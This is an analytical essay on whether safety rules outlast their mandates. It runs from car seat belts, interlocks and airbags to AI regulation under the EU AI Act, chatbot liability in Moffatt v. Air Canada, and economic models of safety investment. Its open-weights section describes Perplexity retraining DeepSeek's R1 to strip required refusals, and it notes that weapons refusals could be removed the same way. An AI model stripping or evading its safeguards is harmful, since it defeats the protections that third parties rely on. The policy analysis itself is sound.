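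Ronan thinks they were wrong. About 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered seat belts. By comparison, only 25% had ordered Ford's automatic transmission in its first year, and 4% had ordered its power steering. Suppliers used to making 50 belt buckles a month got orders for 1,000 a day. Ford's share of new cars rose from 27.6% to 28.4% in a bad year for the industry.

These figures refute the idea that promoting safety ruined Ford's year. They don't show that the safety campaign sold cars, since nobody knows how Ford would have done with the same dull styling and no campaign. Six in seven buyers turned down the seat belts, even though they were cheap and Ford had found in its own tests that they reduced injuries by about 60%.

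Ronan also cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who wrote that GM executives pressed Ford to stop advertising safety because talk of crashes took the romance out of driving. If Nader was right, a company that advertises safety may suffer for frightening its competitors' customers as well as its own.

Ford kept the package for 1957 but stopped advertising it, and added no new safety features that year.

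### The car that would not start

Congress created federal safety standards for cars in 1966, and one of the first required seat belts. Most people did not wear them, so regulators began to favour *passive restraints*, which protect people even if they do nothing. These were either airbags or belts that closed around the occupant automatically.

Carmakers wanted to delay airbags and offered regulators an alternative, the ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had pulled out or fastened their belts. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, recounts a congressman's claim that the White House had intervened in favor of the interlock after President Nixon met Henry Ford II in 1971. Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, and an insurers' research institute supported the book. From August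 1973, new cars needed either passive restraints or an interlock, and most makers chose the interlock.

It raised belt use, at least at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) cites a study in six American cities and suburbs in which 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light.

Drivers still hated the interlock. By mid-October 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that sets the standards, had received more than 400 letters about it, roughly 98% of them hostile. Newspapers reported that faulty interlocks had left people stranded. Many owners disconnected the device, often with a mechanic's help, and belt use in these cars declined. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted against the interlock by 339 to 49.

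President Ford (1974), in his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, said that the act containing the ban renewed the country's commitment to highway safety. More than 56,000 people had died on American roads the year before. The ban stopped regulators from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way of meeting a standard, and it was still in the U.S. Code (2009) 35 years later. Congress relaxed it in 2012. Under the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts*, regulators may now accept an interlock but may not require one.

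Carmakers replaced the interlock with a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. When researchers tested this reminder in rental cars, 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder.

The interlock fits the durability claim because it disappeared as soon as the law stopped requiring it. But the claim usually comes with the assumption that buyers will pay for features that protect them, and the interlock protected the same people who complained about it. It annoyed them on every trip and would help them only in a crash, which most of them did not expect to have. A feature can therefore have a negative *b* even when it protects the buyer.

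The episode also set back other safety rules. In 1976 the Secretary of Transportation suspended the requirement for passive restraints. He thought the technology was ready but expected the public to resist it. Albaum writes that memories of the interlock hindered airbag regulation for ten years.

### Airbags from rejection to requirement

GM planned to build 100,000 cars with airbags for 1974 and a million for 1975, but sold barely 10,000 over three model years. Albaum says this was partly because neither GM nor the government made a serious effort to promote airbags.

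A new Secretary revived the passive restraint rule in 1977, and NHTSA expected it to put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts instead in about 99% of new cars. Owners could permanently detach most of these belts, so the agency, now under President Reagan, concluded that the rule might achieve very little and withdrew it.

Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court sided with them in June 1983. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, wrote that if detachable belts were the problem, the obvious response was to require airbags, and that the agency had not considered doing so. An agency must justify revoking a rule with evidence, much as it must when making one.

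Some laws are much harder to undo than others. President Trump could end the reporting duty for AI developers at once because it rested on an executive order. Reagan's officials could not drop the airbag rule without reasons that would satisfy a court. Congress needs no such reasons, and it repealed the seat belt interlock requirement in little more than a year.

In July 1984, Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole issued a rule requiring carmakers to phase in passive restraints from the 1987 models and fit them to every car by the 1990 models. The rule would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed seat belt laws that met her criteria. Carmakers lobbied hard for such laws. Supporters of airbags lobbied for laws that fell slightly short of the criteria, and California's law contained a clause revoking it if the federal government tried to count it toward the two thirds.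 The airbag rule survived, and states passed belt laws as well. Belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 79% in 2003.

Few people bought Ford's airbags at first. The company offered them on two 1986 family models for about $800, and by February 1987 it had sold 749 cars with them. In May it temporarily cut the price from $815 to $295. In March, regulators had agreed that until September 1993 a car with an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the passenger would satisfy the rule. Ford had said that with this concession it would probably put driver's airbags in most of its American-made family cars.

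In 1988 Chrysler announced that all its cars would have airbags by 1990, citing regulation as the main reason. Journalists then reported that drivers were walking away from terrible crashes. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, cite surveys in which the share of consumers willing to pay $500 extra for an airbag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992. In 1991 Congress specifically required airbags, with deadlines between the 1996 and 1998 model years, but most carmakers installed them earlier.

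### How a mandate can create demand

Economists disagree about how much credit the law deserves. In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, Mannering and Winston (1995) argue that makers supplied airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing to pay as they heard about real crashes from friends and the media. They conclude that the market worked efficiently, and they question the value of safety regulation.

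Albaum replies that this leaves out the 1980s, when buyers did not yet support airbags. The companies that made airbags had entered the business largely because they expected a government standard. Without that prospect, Albaum thinks, the technology would probably have disappeared early in the decade, before buyers could support it, and journalists would have had no survivors to write about.

Both accounts can be right about their own period. Suppose that a safety device costs $800 a car when a factory makes a few thousand and $300 when it makes millions. Buyers who have never seen it work will pay $200, so nobody sells it. A mandate forces makers to build millions, and the cost falls to $300. If experience then persuades buyers that the device is worth $400, makers will keep fitting it even if the legislature repeals the mandate. (The figures are invented, but the Harvard researcher John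 Graham and colleagues put the cost of two airbags at $410 in 1997, about half of what Ford had first charged for one.)

Under the durability claim, *b* does not depend on the legislature. But in this example the law raises *b* and lowers *c*, which is why the feature remains after the law is gone.

The best evidence that this happened with airbags comes from Europe, where, Albaum notes, governments never required them. Mercedes-Benz sold few airbags there in the early 1980s, and demand grew only after the American experience became widely known. European carmakers then fitted them without any penalty *F*. The American requirement is still in force, so Europe is the closest test of what buyers would support without one.

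But not all buyers came to want airbags. Rohlfs and colleagues compared used-car prices for the same model just before and just after it gained airbags. In 1991 a driver's airbag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to the price, in 2010 dollars. The premium then shrank by $300 to $1,100 a year and turned negative in the early 2000s. The keenest buyers set the price while airbags were scarce, but once most cars had them, the price reflected people who cared less about airbags or distrusted them.

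The estimates are imprecise, but the distrust had a basis. Early airbags inflated with enough force to kill children and small adults, even in minor crashes. These deaths peaked at 53 in 1997 and fell to 6 in 2002, after makers reduced the force and more parents put children in the back seat. By then, airbags had saved thousands of people. When regulators let owners at particular risk install an off switch, very few did.

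If some buyers would still pay to avoid an airbag, carmakers could sell them cheaper cars without one if the law allowed it. The mandate therefore still matters for those buyers and their passengers, though most buyers no longer need it.

### Stability control, which came before its rule

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide away from the direction the driver is steering. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1995. NHTSA did not issue a rule requiring it until April 2007, and gave carmakers until September 2011 to fit it to all new cars and light trucks.

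The agency found that about 29% of 2006 models already had stability control and that makers planned to put it in 71% of 2011 models without a rule. It expected the system to prevent about a third of single-vehicle crashes in cars and more than half of those in sport utility vehicles, for about $111 on a vehicle that already had anti-lock brakes. Makers were already adding stability control to most models voluntarily, and the rule mainly extended it to the rest.

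Side airbags spread in a similar way. By the end of 2002 about a third of new American vehicles had them, though no rule required them. Albaum attributes this largely to the popularity of front airbags, so the mandate for front airbags may have created demand for a product it did not cover. Regulators had also asked the industry for a voluntary testing standard to protect children from side airbags, and makers knew that regulators might impose a mandatory one if they refused.

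| Feature | What it cost the driver | Who benefited | What sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's belts and padding, 1956 | Up to $25, and the effort of buckling up | People in the car | Some demand, then a federal standard for belts |
| Ignition interlock, 1974 | A nuisance on every trip | People in the car | Only the law |
| Airbags | A higher price, paid once | People in the car, except some children and small adults | The law, then mostly demand |
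| Stability control | A higher price, paid once | People in the car, and some outside it | Mostly demand, then the law |

The interlock and the airbag both came from the campaign to protect people who would not buckle up, but they differed in how often drivers had to put up with them and whether anyone could see them work. Drivers had to deal with the interlock every time they started the car, and one who survived a crash because of it would have credited the seat belt. An airbag goes unnoticed for years, and when it saves someone, its role is visible enough to make the news.

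The interlock also had little time to gain acceptance. It might have become more popular as it grew more reliable and people got used to belts, but it could not help owners get used to belts once they had disconnected it.

### Why airlines keep quiet

Airlines seem to have reached GM's conclusion about frightening customers long before GM did. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, any of which might make a reader think of a crash.

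Gioino argues in Fortune that Amodei links Anthropic so closely with safety that he implies AI in general is unsafe, a mistake airlines learned to avoid. Gioino cites polls in which nearly half of Americans under 30 said AI did more harm than good, and more than three quarters of Americans said they trusted it only sometimes or rarely.

The polls show distrust but not its cause. Amodei blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, and people may also have based their opinions on their own use of the products. Anthropic's sales to businesses grew enormously while he was giving his warnings, so any harm the warnings did to demand must have been small or limited to the general public.

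Gioino's other example is Pan Am, which spent the 1980s assuring passengers that it was safe from hijackers and bombs. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Amodei warns of danger, so the closer parallel to Pan Am would be a developer that advertised its safeguards as reliable shortly before they failed.

One reply to the argument as a whole is that airlines can stay silent about safety because passengers assume that the government certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and investigates crashes. AI developers have no comparable regulator. The American government's review of new models before release is voluntary, and much of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour in AI models comes from the companies' own reports. If the companies stopped reporting it, customers would have less information and legislators would have less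 reason to act.

Silence about safety can work as marketing even without a strong regulator to guarantee safety. The airlines' taboo on mentioning it dates from the 1930s, when the federal government had been licensing pilots and aircraft for only a few years and flying was far more dangerous than it is now. The silence evidently helped to sell tickets even then. A strong regulator does, however, make it harmless to passengers.

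### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments count car crashes, so officials in 1974 knew how many people had died on the roads the year before. Researchers could also stand at an intersection and compare belt use in 1973 and 1974 cars. Nobody has a comparable count of the fraud, bad advice or cyberattacks that AI models have assisted, let alone of those that safeguards have prevented. A regulator defending an unpopular AI safeguard would therefore have much weaker evidence than NHTSA had when it tried and failed to keep the interlock requirement.

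The American car fleet also changes slowly. Every new car had two front airbags by 1998, but only about two thirds of the cars on the road did in 2005. If the airbag requirement had been repealed, cars already sold would have kept their airbags for years. An AI developer can weaken a safeguard for all its customers overnight, so a law has less time to build demand for the safeguard before a repeal takes effect. The developer can also strengthen or fix a safeguard just as fast, so a bad one need not annoy people for a whole model year. Open-weight models are closer to the 1974 cars, because the people who run them can disable safeguards they dislike.

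The largest difference is in who gets hurt. Car buyers and their families ride in the cars they buy, so buyers had a personal reason to want airbags once they believed airbags worked. This makes airbags a reasonable guide to AI features that protect the user, such as resistance to sycophancy. A law requiring developers to measure and publish how often their models flatter people might lead buyers to ask for honest ones.

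The airbag record is a poor guide to safeguards against biological weapons. Experience can make these safeguards less burdensome, as it did for airbags. Anthropic's revised biology classifier, for example, interrupted far fewer harmless questions than the original. But such a safeguard mostly protects people the customer doesn't know, and if it works, they never learn that they were in danger. No survivors will publicly recommend it, so a mandate could lower *c* for decades without raising *b*.

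## A company chatbot on a bought model: which rules apply at which layer

Regulators could require carmakers to install airbags because one company puts the whole car on the market, but a company's chatbot often combines the work of three: the model developer, the application builder and the deployer. Each has different legal duties and can fix different faults. In the best-known case about a company chatbot, the customer made a claim against only the deployer.

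### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. While booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website that day, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of getting their ticket. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for a refund within the week. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not pay.

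Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the argument remarkable and wrote that it amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

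Rivers found that the airline had committed *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they reasonably rely on and lose money by. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service. It had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes he listed actually give damages of C$670.88, so two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

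The law scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in an email to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada might have done better if it had produced the contract terms it relied on, because Rivers rejected its contract defence when it only described them.

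The chatbot probably did not use a large language model, because Moffatt consulted it weeks before ChatGPT's release. But the reasoning depends on whose website it was, not on how the chatbot worked. In January 2026, a California statute took effect that rules out a version of the airline's defence. Companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability there by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

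An award of C$812 gives an airline little financial reason to fix its chatbot. Suppose a chatbot misstates a refund rule to 1,000 passengers a year, costing each of them $650, and one in fifty goes to a tribunal and wins. The passengers lose $650,000, but the airline pays only $13,000 in damages, which alone doesn't justify a $50,000 repair. Bad publicity could easily cost the airline enough to make the repair worthwhile.

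### Three companies and one wrong answer

Suppose an airline rents a language model through a software company, and the resulting chatbot promises a refund the airline does not offer. The airline may have supplied last year's policy, which only the airline can correct. The software company's program may have retrieved the wrong page. Or the model may have received the right page and still made something up, as InstructGPT did in about a fifth of tasks of this kind. The model's developer can make such errors rarer for all its customers by training a better model, and the software company can add a check that compares each answer with the policy before the passenger sees it.

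The passenger can claim against the airline without knowing which of these happened. The airline can try to recover its loss from the software company, and the software company from the developer, as far as their contracts allow. A passenger would struggle to sue the developer directly, because the two have no contract and courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss caused by a stranger's carelessness.

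Making the airline pay for its chatbot's mistakes works well when the chatbot repeats an outdated policy, because the airline is best placed to keep its own rules current. It works less well when the model makes something up, because the airline cannot train it to stop. But the airline still has a reason to buy a model that makes fewer mistakes, so legal pressure on the deployer also gives the developer a commercial reason to build one.

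In the inequality, the airline's expected penalty *pF* becomes part of the developer's benefit *b*, which is another way *b* can depend on a legislature. The customer may be willing to pay for accuracy because of the law, even if the developer sees only the willingness to pay. If a legislature relieved airlines of this liability, demand for accurate models would probably fall.

### What the AI Act requires of each layer

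The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models, applications and deployers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* usually treats a model as *general-purpose* if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training GPT-3 took about three times as many calculations, so almost any language model an airline would rent qualifies.

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the developer's basic duties, which are to keep technical documentation for regulators, give builders enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. These duties mostly concern information, and none sets a standard for how accurately a model must answer a question about refunds.

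Extra duties apply to models that may pose *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The law presumes that a model poses such risks once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is not so capable. It must also try to make the model misbehave in tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An airline could hardly do this work itself, and it has no commercial reason to test whether its refund chatbot can explain how to make a pathogen.

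These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to a model, require corrections and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Anthropic, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate. Until now the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

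A software company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model does not normally take on the model developer's duties. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the company must instead follow the rules for AI systems. These mainly require an airline's refund chatbot to tell passengers that they are talking to an AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. This would matter if the airline's agent contacted a hotel about a stranded passenger.

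The airline itself has few duties under the Act. It must take steps to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the Digital Omnibus made clear that it need not guarantee any particular level.

| Layer | What applies in December 2026 | What the Omnibus postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, plus testing and risk reduction for the most capable models | Nothing, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
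| Application builder | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and marking generated content so that software can detect it | For high-risk applications: risk management, data checks, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity |
| Deployer | Supporting staff's understanding of AI, and labelling deepfakes | For high-risk applications: human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs and telling the people affected |

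(The Act's bans on certain practices, including the new one on nudification, also apply now.)

Enforcement is split in a similar way. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority supervises an airline's chatbot built on it. Builders can also report a model developer to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. This gives a small software company some leverage over a much larger supplier, although it may hesitate to report a company whose model it needs.

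### The postponed rules

*High-risk* applications are those the Act singles out because mistakes could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The Omnibus delayed most of the duties for them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030.

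The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them. But the delay also means that the people the rules are meant to protect must wait. Some applications will escape the rules for even longer, because a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design.

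That exemption gives companies a reason to release a product early and then leave it unchanged. An AI product may not stay exempt for long, because builders often replace the underlying model, and a replacement could well count as a significant change. A company might still delay switching to a safer model to avoid the new duties.

The postponement is only a partial test of durability because it removed a penalty that companies expected, not one that already applied to them. A bank that had installed record-keeping software by July 2026 probably kept it, while one that had put off the purchase gained 16 months. Researchers could measure the law's effect by comparing what the two kinds of bank do before December 2027.

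### When retraining creates a new provider

An airline might retrain a model on its conversations with passengers. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act does not address who is responsible after such a change. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat this as likely when retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes.

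This threshold spares thousands of ordinary businesses from duties designed for developers. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, the airline would need to use more than ten times the computation that went into training GPT-3 before those duties applied to it.

But computation is a poor measure of how much retraining has changed a model's behaviour. InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training, yet it changed what the product was good for. A company could also weaken a model's refusals while staying far below the one-third threshold. The Commission might argue that such a change affects systemic risk, however little computation it took. A company that relied on the threshold alone would be taking a risk, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

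### Compensation from 9 December

A separate EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, deals with injuries. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can in some circumstances presume one.

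The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a European passenger in Moffatt's position would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and the maker of a defective component, such as the model, can be liable too. Agent Liability EU's *AI liability chain* explains that if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract but can't use a contract to avoid paying the victim. A business that only uses another company's chatbot is not a manufacturer under the directive, though it may become one by selling the chatbot under its own name.

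A chatbot maker's liability will depend largely on how courts separate software from information. The directive counts software, but not information, as a product. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, its maker may argue that information harmed the patient, as a mistake in a medical book might. The patient can answer that a medical chatbot exists to give sound advice, so one that recommends a dangerous dose is defective software. The patient seems to have the better argument, but companies won't know how much liability they face until courts have decided some cases.

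### The same chatbot in a clinic

Suppose a clinic buys the airline's chatbot, replaces the refund policy with medical guidance and invites patients to describe their symptoms. The model is the same, but a wrong answer can now injure someone, and the law treats the product differently.

In the EU, software intended for diagnosis or treatment already falls under medical device rules, which often require an outside body to assess it before sale. From August 2028, the AI Act will add its own duties where such an assessment is required. The clinic may then become the provider, because under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

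The original seller must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give the clinic access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Sellers have a second reason to include such a statement. According to Mayer Brown, draft guidance from the Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider advertises it for broad use without excluding high-risk uses. Many sellers will therefore write "not for medical use" in their terms. This warns clinics, but it does not help a passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about chest pains.

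A clinic or other deployer that uses a high-risk system as intended has lighter duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to appoint competent people with the authority to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and stop using the system if it appears dangerous.

The same chatbot in a bank would fall between the airline and the clinic. If it only finds documents for a loan officer, that may count as preparatory work and exempt it from the high-risk rules, but recommending that the officer refuse a loan would not. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* would also require the bank to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it to judge their creditworthiness.

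| | Airline refunds | Bank loans | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely harm from a wrong answer** | A lost refund | An unfair refusal | An injury |
| **High-risk duties under the AI Act** | None | From 2 December 2027, if the chatbot judges applicants | From 2 August 2028, if the device needs outside assessment |
| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Does not cover the loss | Does not usually cover the loss | Covers the injury |
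| **Main American rules** | Consumer and contract law | Credit law | Medical device law |

The United States relies much more on rules about use. Federal law sets no general safety standard for a language model, but the Food and Drug Administration can regulate software as a medical device if its seller intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software that advises doctors who can check the reasons for its advice, but the exemption does not cover advice to patients. A credit law from the 1970s requires a lender that rejects an applicant to be able to give specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. State regulators oversee how insurers set prices and handle claims.

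These older rules may last longer than laws written about AI. After President Trump revoked the testing order for AI developers, lenders still had to explain why they refused credit. The EU postponed its high-risk rules for medical AI, but its medical device law remained in force. A government that wants to stop regulating AI has no particular reason to repeal a credit law, and lenders, courts and consumer groups have decades of practice working with it.

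Rules about use also leave gaps. A developer can often keep a general chatbot outside medical device law by not selling it for diagnosis, even though many people will ask it about their symptoms. The rules also mainly protect the people a regulator already has in mind, such as patients and borrowers. A medical regulator would not ordinarily test whether a clinic's chatbot could help someone with a cyberattack, so if anyone tests for that, it has to be at the model layer.

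### Contracts, purchasing and insurance

A deployer often cannot meet its legal duties without help from its suppliers. A bank, for example, cannot explain why it refused a loan if its supplier will not tell it how the AI system reached its recommendation. American insurance regulators addressed this problem in 2023 by agreeing on a model bulletin that tells insurers to seek audit rights and cooperation from their AI suppliers. Many states have adopted it.

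The AI Act will make such agreements compulsory for high-risk applications. The builder and its suppliers, including the model developer, will have to set out in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the builder will get. The AI Office can publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The duty to make them is part of the postponed rules, so for now a builder has to rely on the general documentation every developer owes it and whatever it can negotiate.

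*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) shows why negotiation can be difficult. Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's GPT models, so a company that builds on Copilot may have a supplier that lacks full information about the model. Another company may rent a model through a cloud service and have no contract with the developer. An AI agent may call a search engine whose owner doesn't know that a high-risk application is using it and hasn't agreed to help with that application's paperwork.

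Schnurr also worries that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk customers if they find their duties uncertain or excessive, and that patients would then lose useful products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the same Brussels research centre, notes that the rules may draw in companies that work outside high-risk areas. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes Schnurr's paper, and suppliers of this kind would benefit from lighter duties. Excessive duties are a real danger for small suppliers, but a large developer that already keeps documentation for regulators can share much of it at little extra cost.

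Contract terms also depend on the customer's bargaining power. A bank that spends $10 million a year on a model can ask for test results, notice of changes and compensation if something goes wrong. A small clinic usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, which may limit the developer's liability to roughly what the clinic has paid. Under such a limit, if the law makes the clinic pay for harm, the clinic can recover only about that amount from the developer.

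Buyers can combine their influence by using common purchasing standards. Some ask suppliers for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but not that a particular model is safe. Governments can also use their purchases to influence developers. In July 2025, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in their contracts for language models. Buyers can therefore use a purchasing standard to make any demand of the developer, including one that has little to do with safety, and a new government can change its standard without passing a law.

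Insurers affect deployers by deciding what to cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses in general liability policies to exclude harm caused by generative AI. A deployer whose policy has such a clause would itself have to pay for a serious accident, so it has more reason to demand protection from its supplier. Other deployers may buy special cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. An insurer that takes on this risk has a reason to test the tool first and to charge more for an unreliable one.

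Insurance works best when accidents are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. It therefore suits mistaken refunds better than catastrophes, which would be too rare to price and too large to pay for. An exclusion can make matters worse if a small deployer operates uninsured and a lawsuit would bankrupt it, because its incentive to prevent harm is then as weak as that of a developer facing damages larger than its own value.

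### Rules do not travel with the weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair or withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them.

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing documentation for regulators and builders, but still requires a copyright policy and a summary of training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must test them and reduce the danger whether or not they publish the weights. The future duty to make written agreements exempts open-source tools but not general-purpose models. As written, it might require a developer to make an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk application on its model, including companies it does not know about.

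Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can remove behaviour that the law required, as happened with DeepSeek's R1. The Chinese developer published the reasoning model's weights in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone modify them. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, R1 either refused to answer or repeated the government's position. Within a month the American search company Perplexity had retrained the model to answer such questions and published the new weights as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that the retrained model still reasoned about as well as the original.

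China had not repealed its censorship rules or stopped enforcing them, but Perplexity could ignore them because it was an American company. *F* was therefore effectively zero for it, and the retraining was cheap. With open weights, a required behaviour can disappear while the law behind it remains in force. Political censorship is not a safety feature, and many people would consider its removal an improvement. But somebody outside the developer's country may also have the ability and a reason to remove refusals to help with weapons.

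Rules for deployers can partly make up for this, because they apply to the use of a model wherever it came from. A French hospital that runs a retrained copy of R1 must still obey medical device law, which can be enforced because the hospital has a known address, a licence to lose and patients who can sue. Those means of enforcement don't work on a criminal who runs the same copy at home. Against that user, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model matters more than training it to refuse requests. If a developer removes detailed material on pathogens from the training data, a downloader has less dangerous knowledge to recover, though a determined one could try to add it back and the model may become less useful to biologists.

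## Two economic models of who pays for safety

A rule for one layer can change what companies on the other layers do. If application builders must meet a safety standard, the model developer might do more safety work to win their business, or it might do less and leave the work to them. The laws are too new for anyone to know which will happen, and two recent economic models predict different outcomes.

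Tsoy (2026) finds in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that a minimum standard does not reduce safety as long as the companies stay in the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) find in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* that a weak minimum standard can reduce safety.

### How Tsoy's model works

Tsoy imagines several competing travel agencies that rent the same language model for their customer service chatbots. The chatbot saves each agency money, but it sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to fines. Training the model on more safety data makes such mistakes rarer, and both the developer and the agencies can pay for it.

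The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to use.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

All of them maximise profit and foresee the later steps. The developer pays nothing for accidents, so it cares about safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

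The formulas use the symbols below, with invented values for an example with two firms.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Number of competing firms | 2 |
| *n* | Safety data the developer uses (1 means no extra training) | The developer chooses |
| *k* | Safety data each firm adds | The firm chooses |
| *ρ* | How well the developer's data suit the firms' needs, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
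| *b* | Accident cost per sale without extra safety training | *bA* = 10,000 |
| *A* | How much profit a firm loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit | *bA* = 10,000 |
| *β* | How quickly accident costs fall as safety data grow | 1 |
| *λ* | What one data point costs a firm | $1 |
| *λ*ₚ | What one data point costs the developer | $0.01 |
| *φ* | The developer's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
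| *γ* | How similar the firms' products are, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

(Tsoy's *b* has nothing to do with the benefit *b* in the earlier inequality.)

The developer's data help every firm, but a firm's own data fit its business better. Tsoy therefore counts *n* data points from the developer as only *n*^*ρ*. A firm that adds *k* of its own reaches a total of *k* + *n*^*ρ*, and each sale then costs it

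*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*,

where *a* is the cost per sale with a perfectly trained model. The firm wants to keep adding data until the next data point would save it less than *λ*. That happens when the total reaches

*k*ₘ = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

The firm counts what the developer has already contributed and makes up the difference:

*k** = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*).

A firm spends less on safety when the developer does more.

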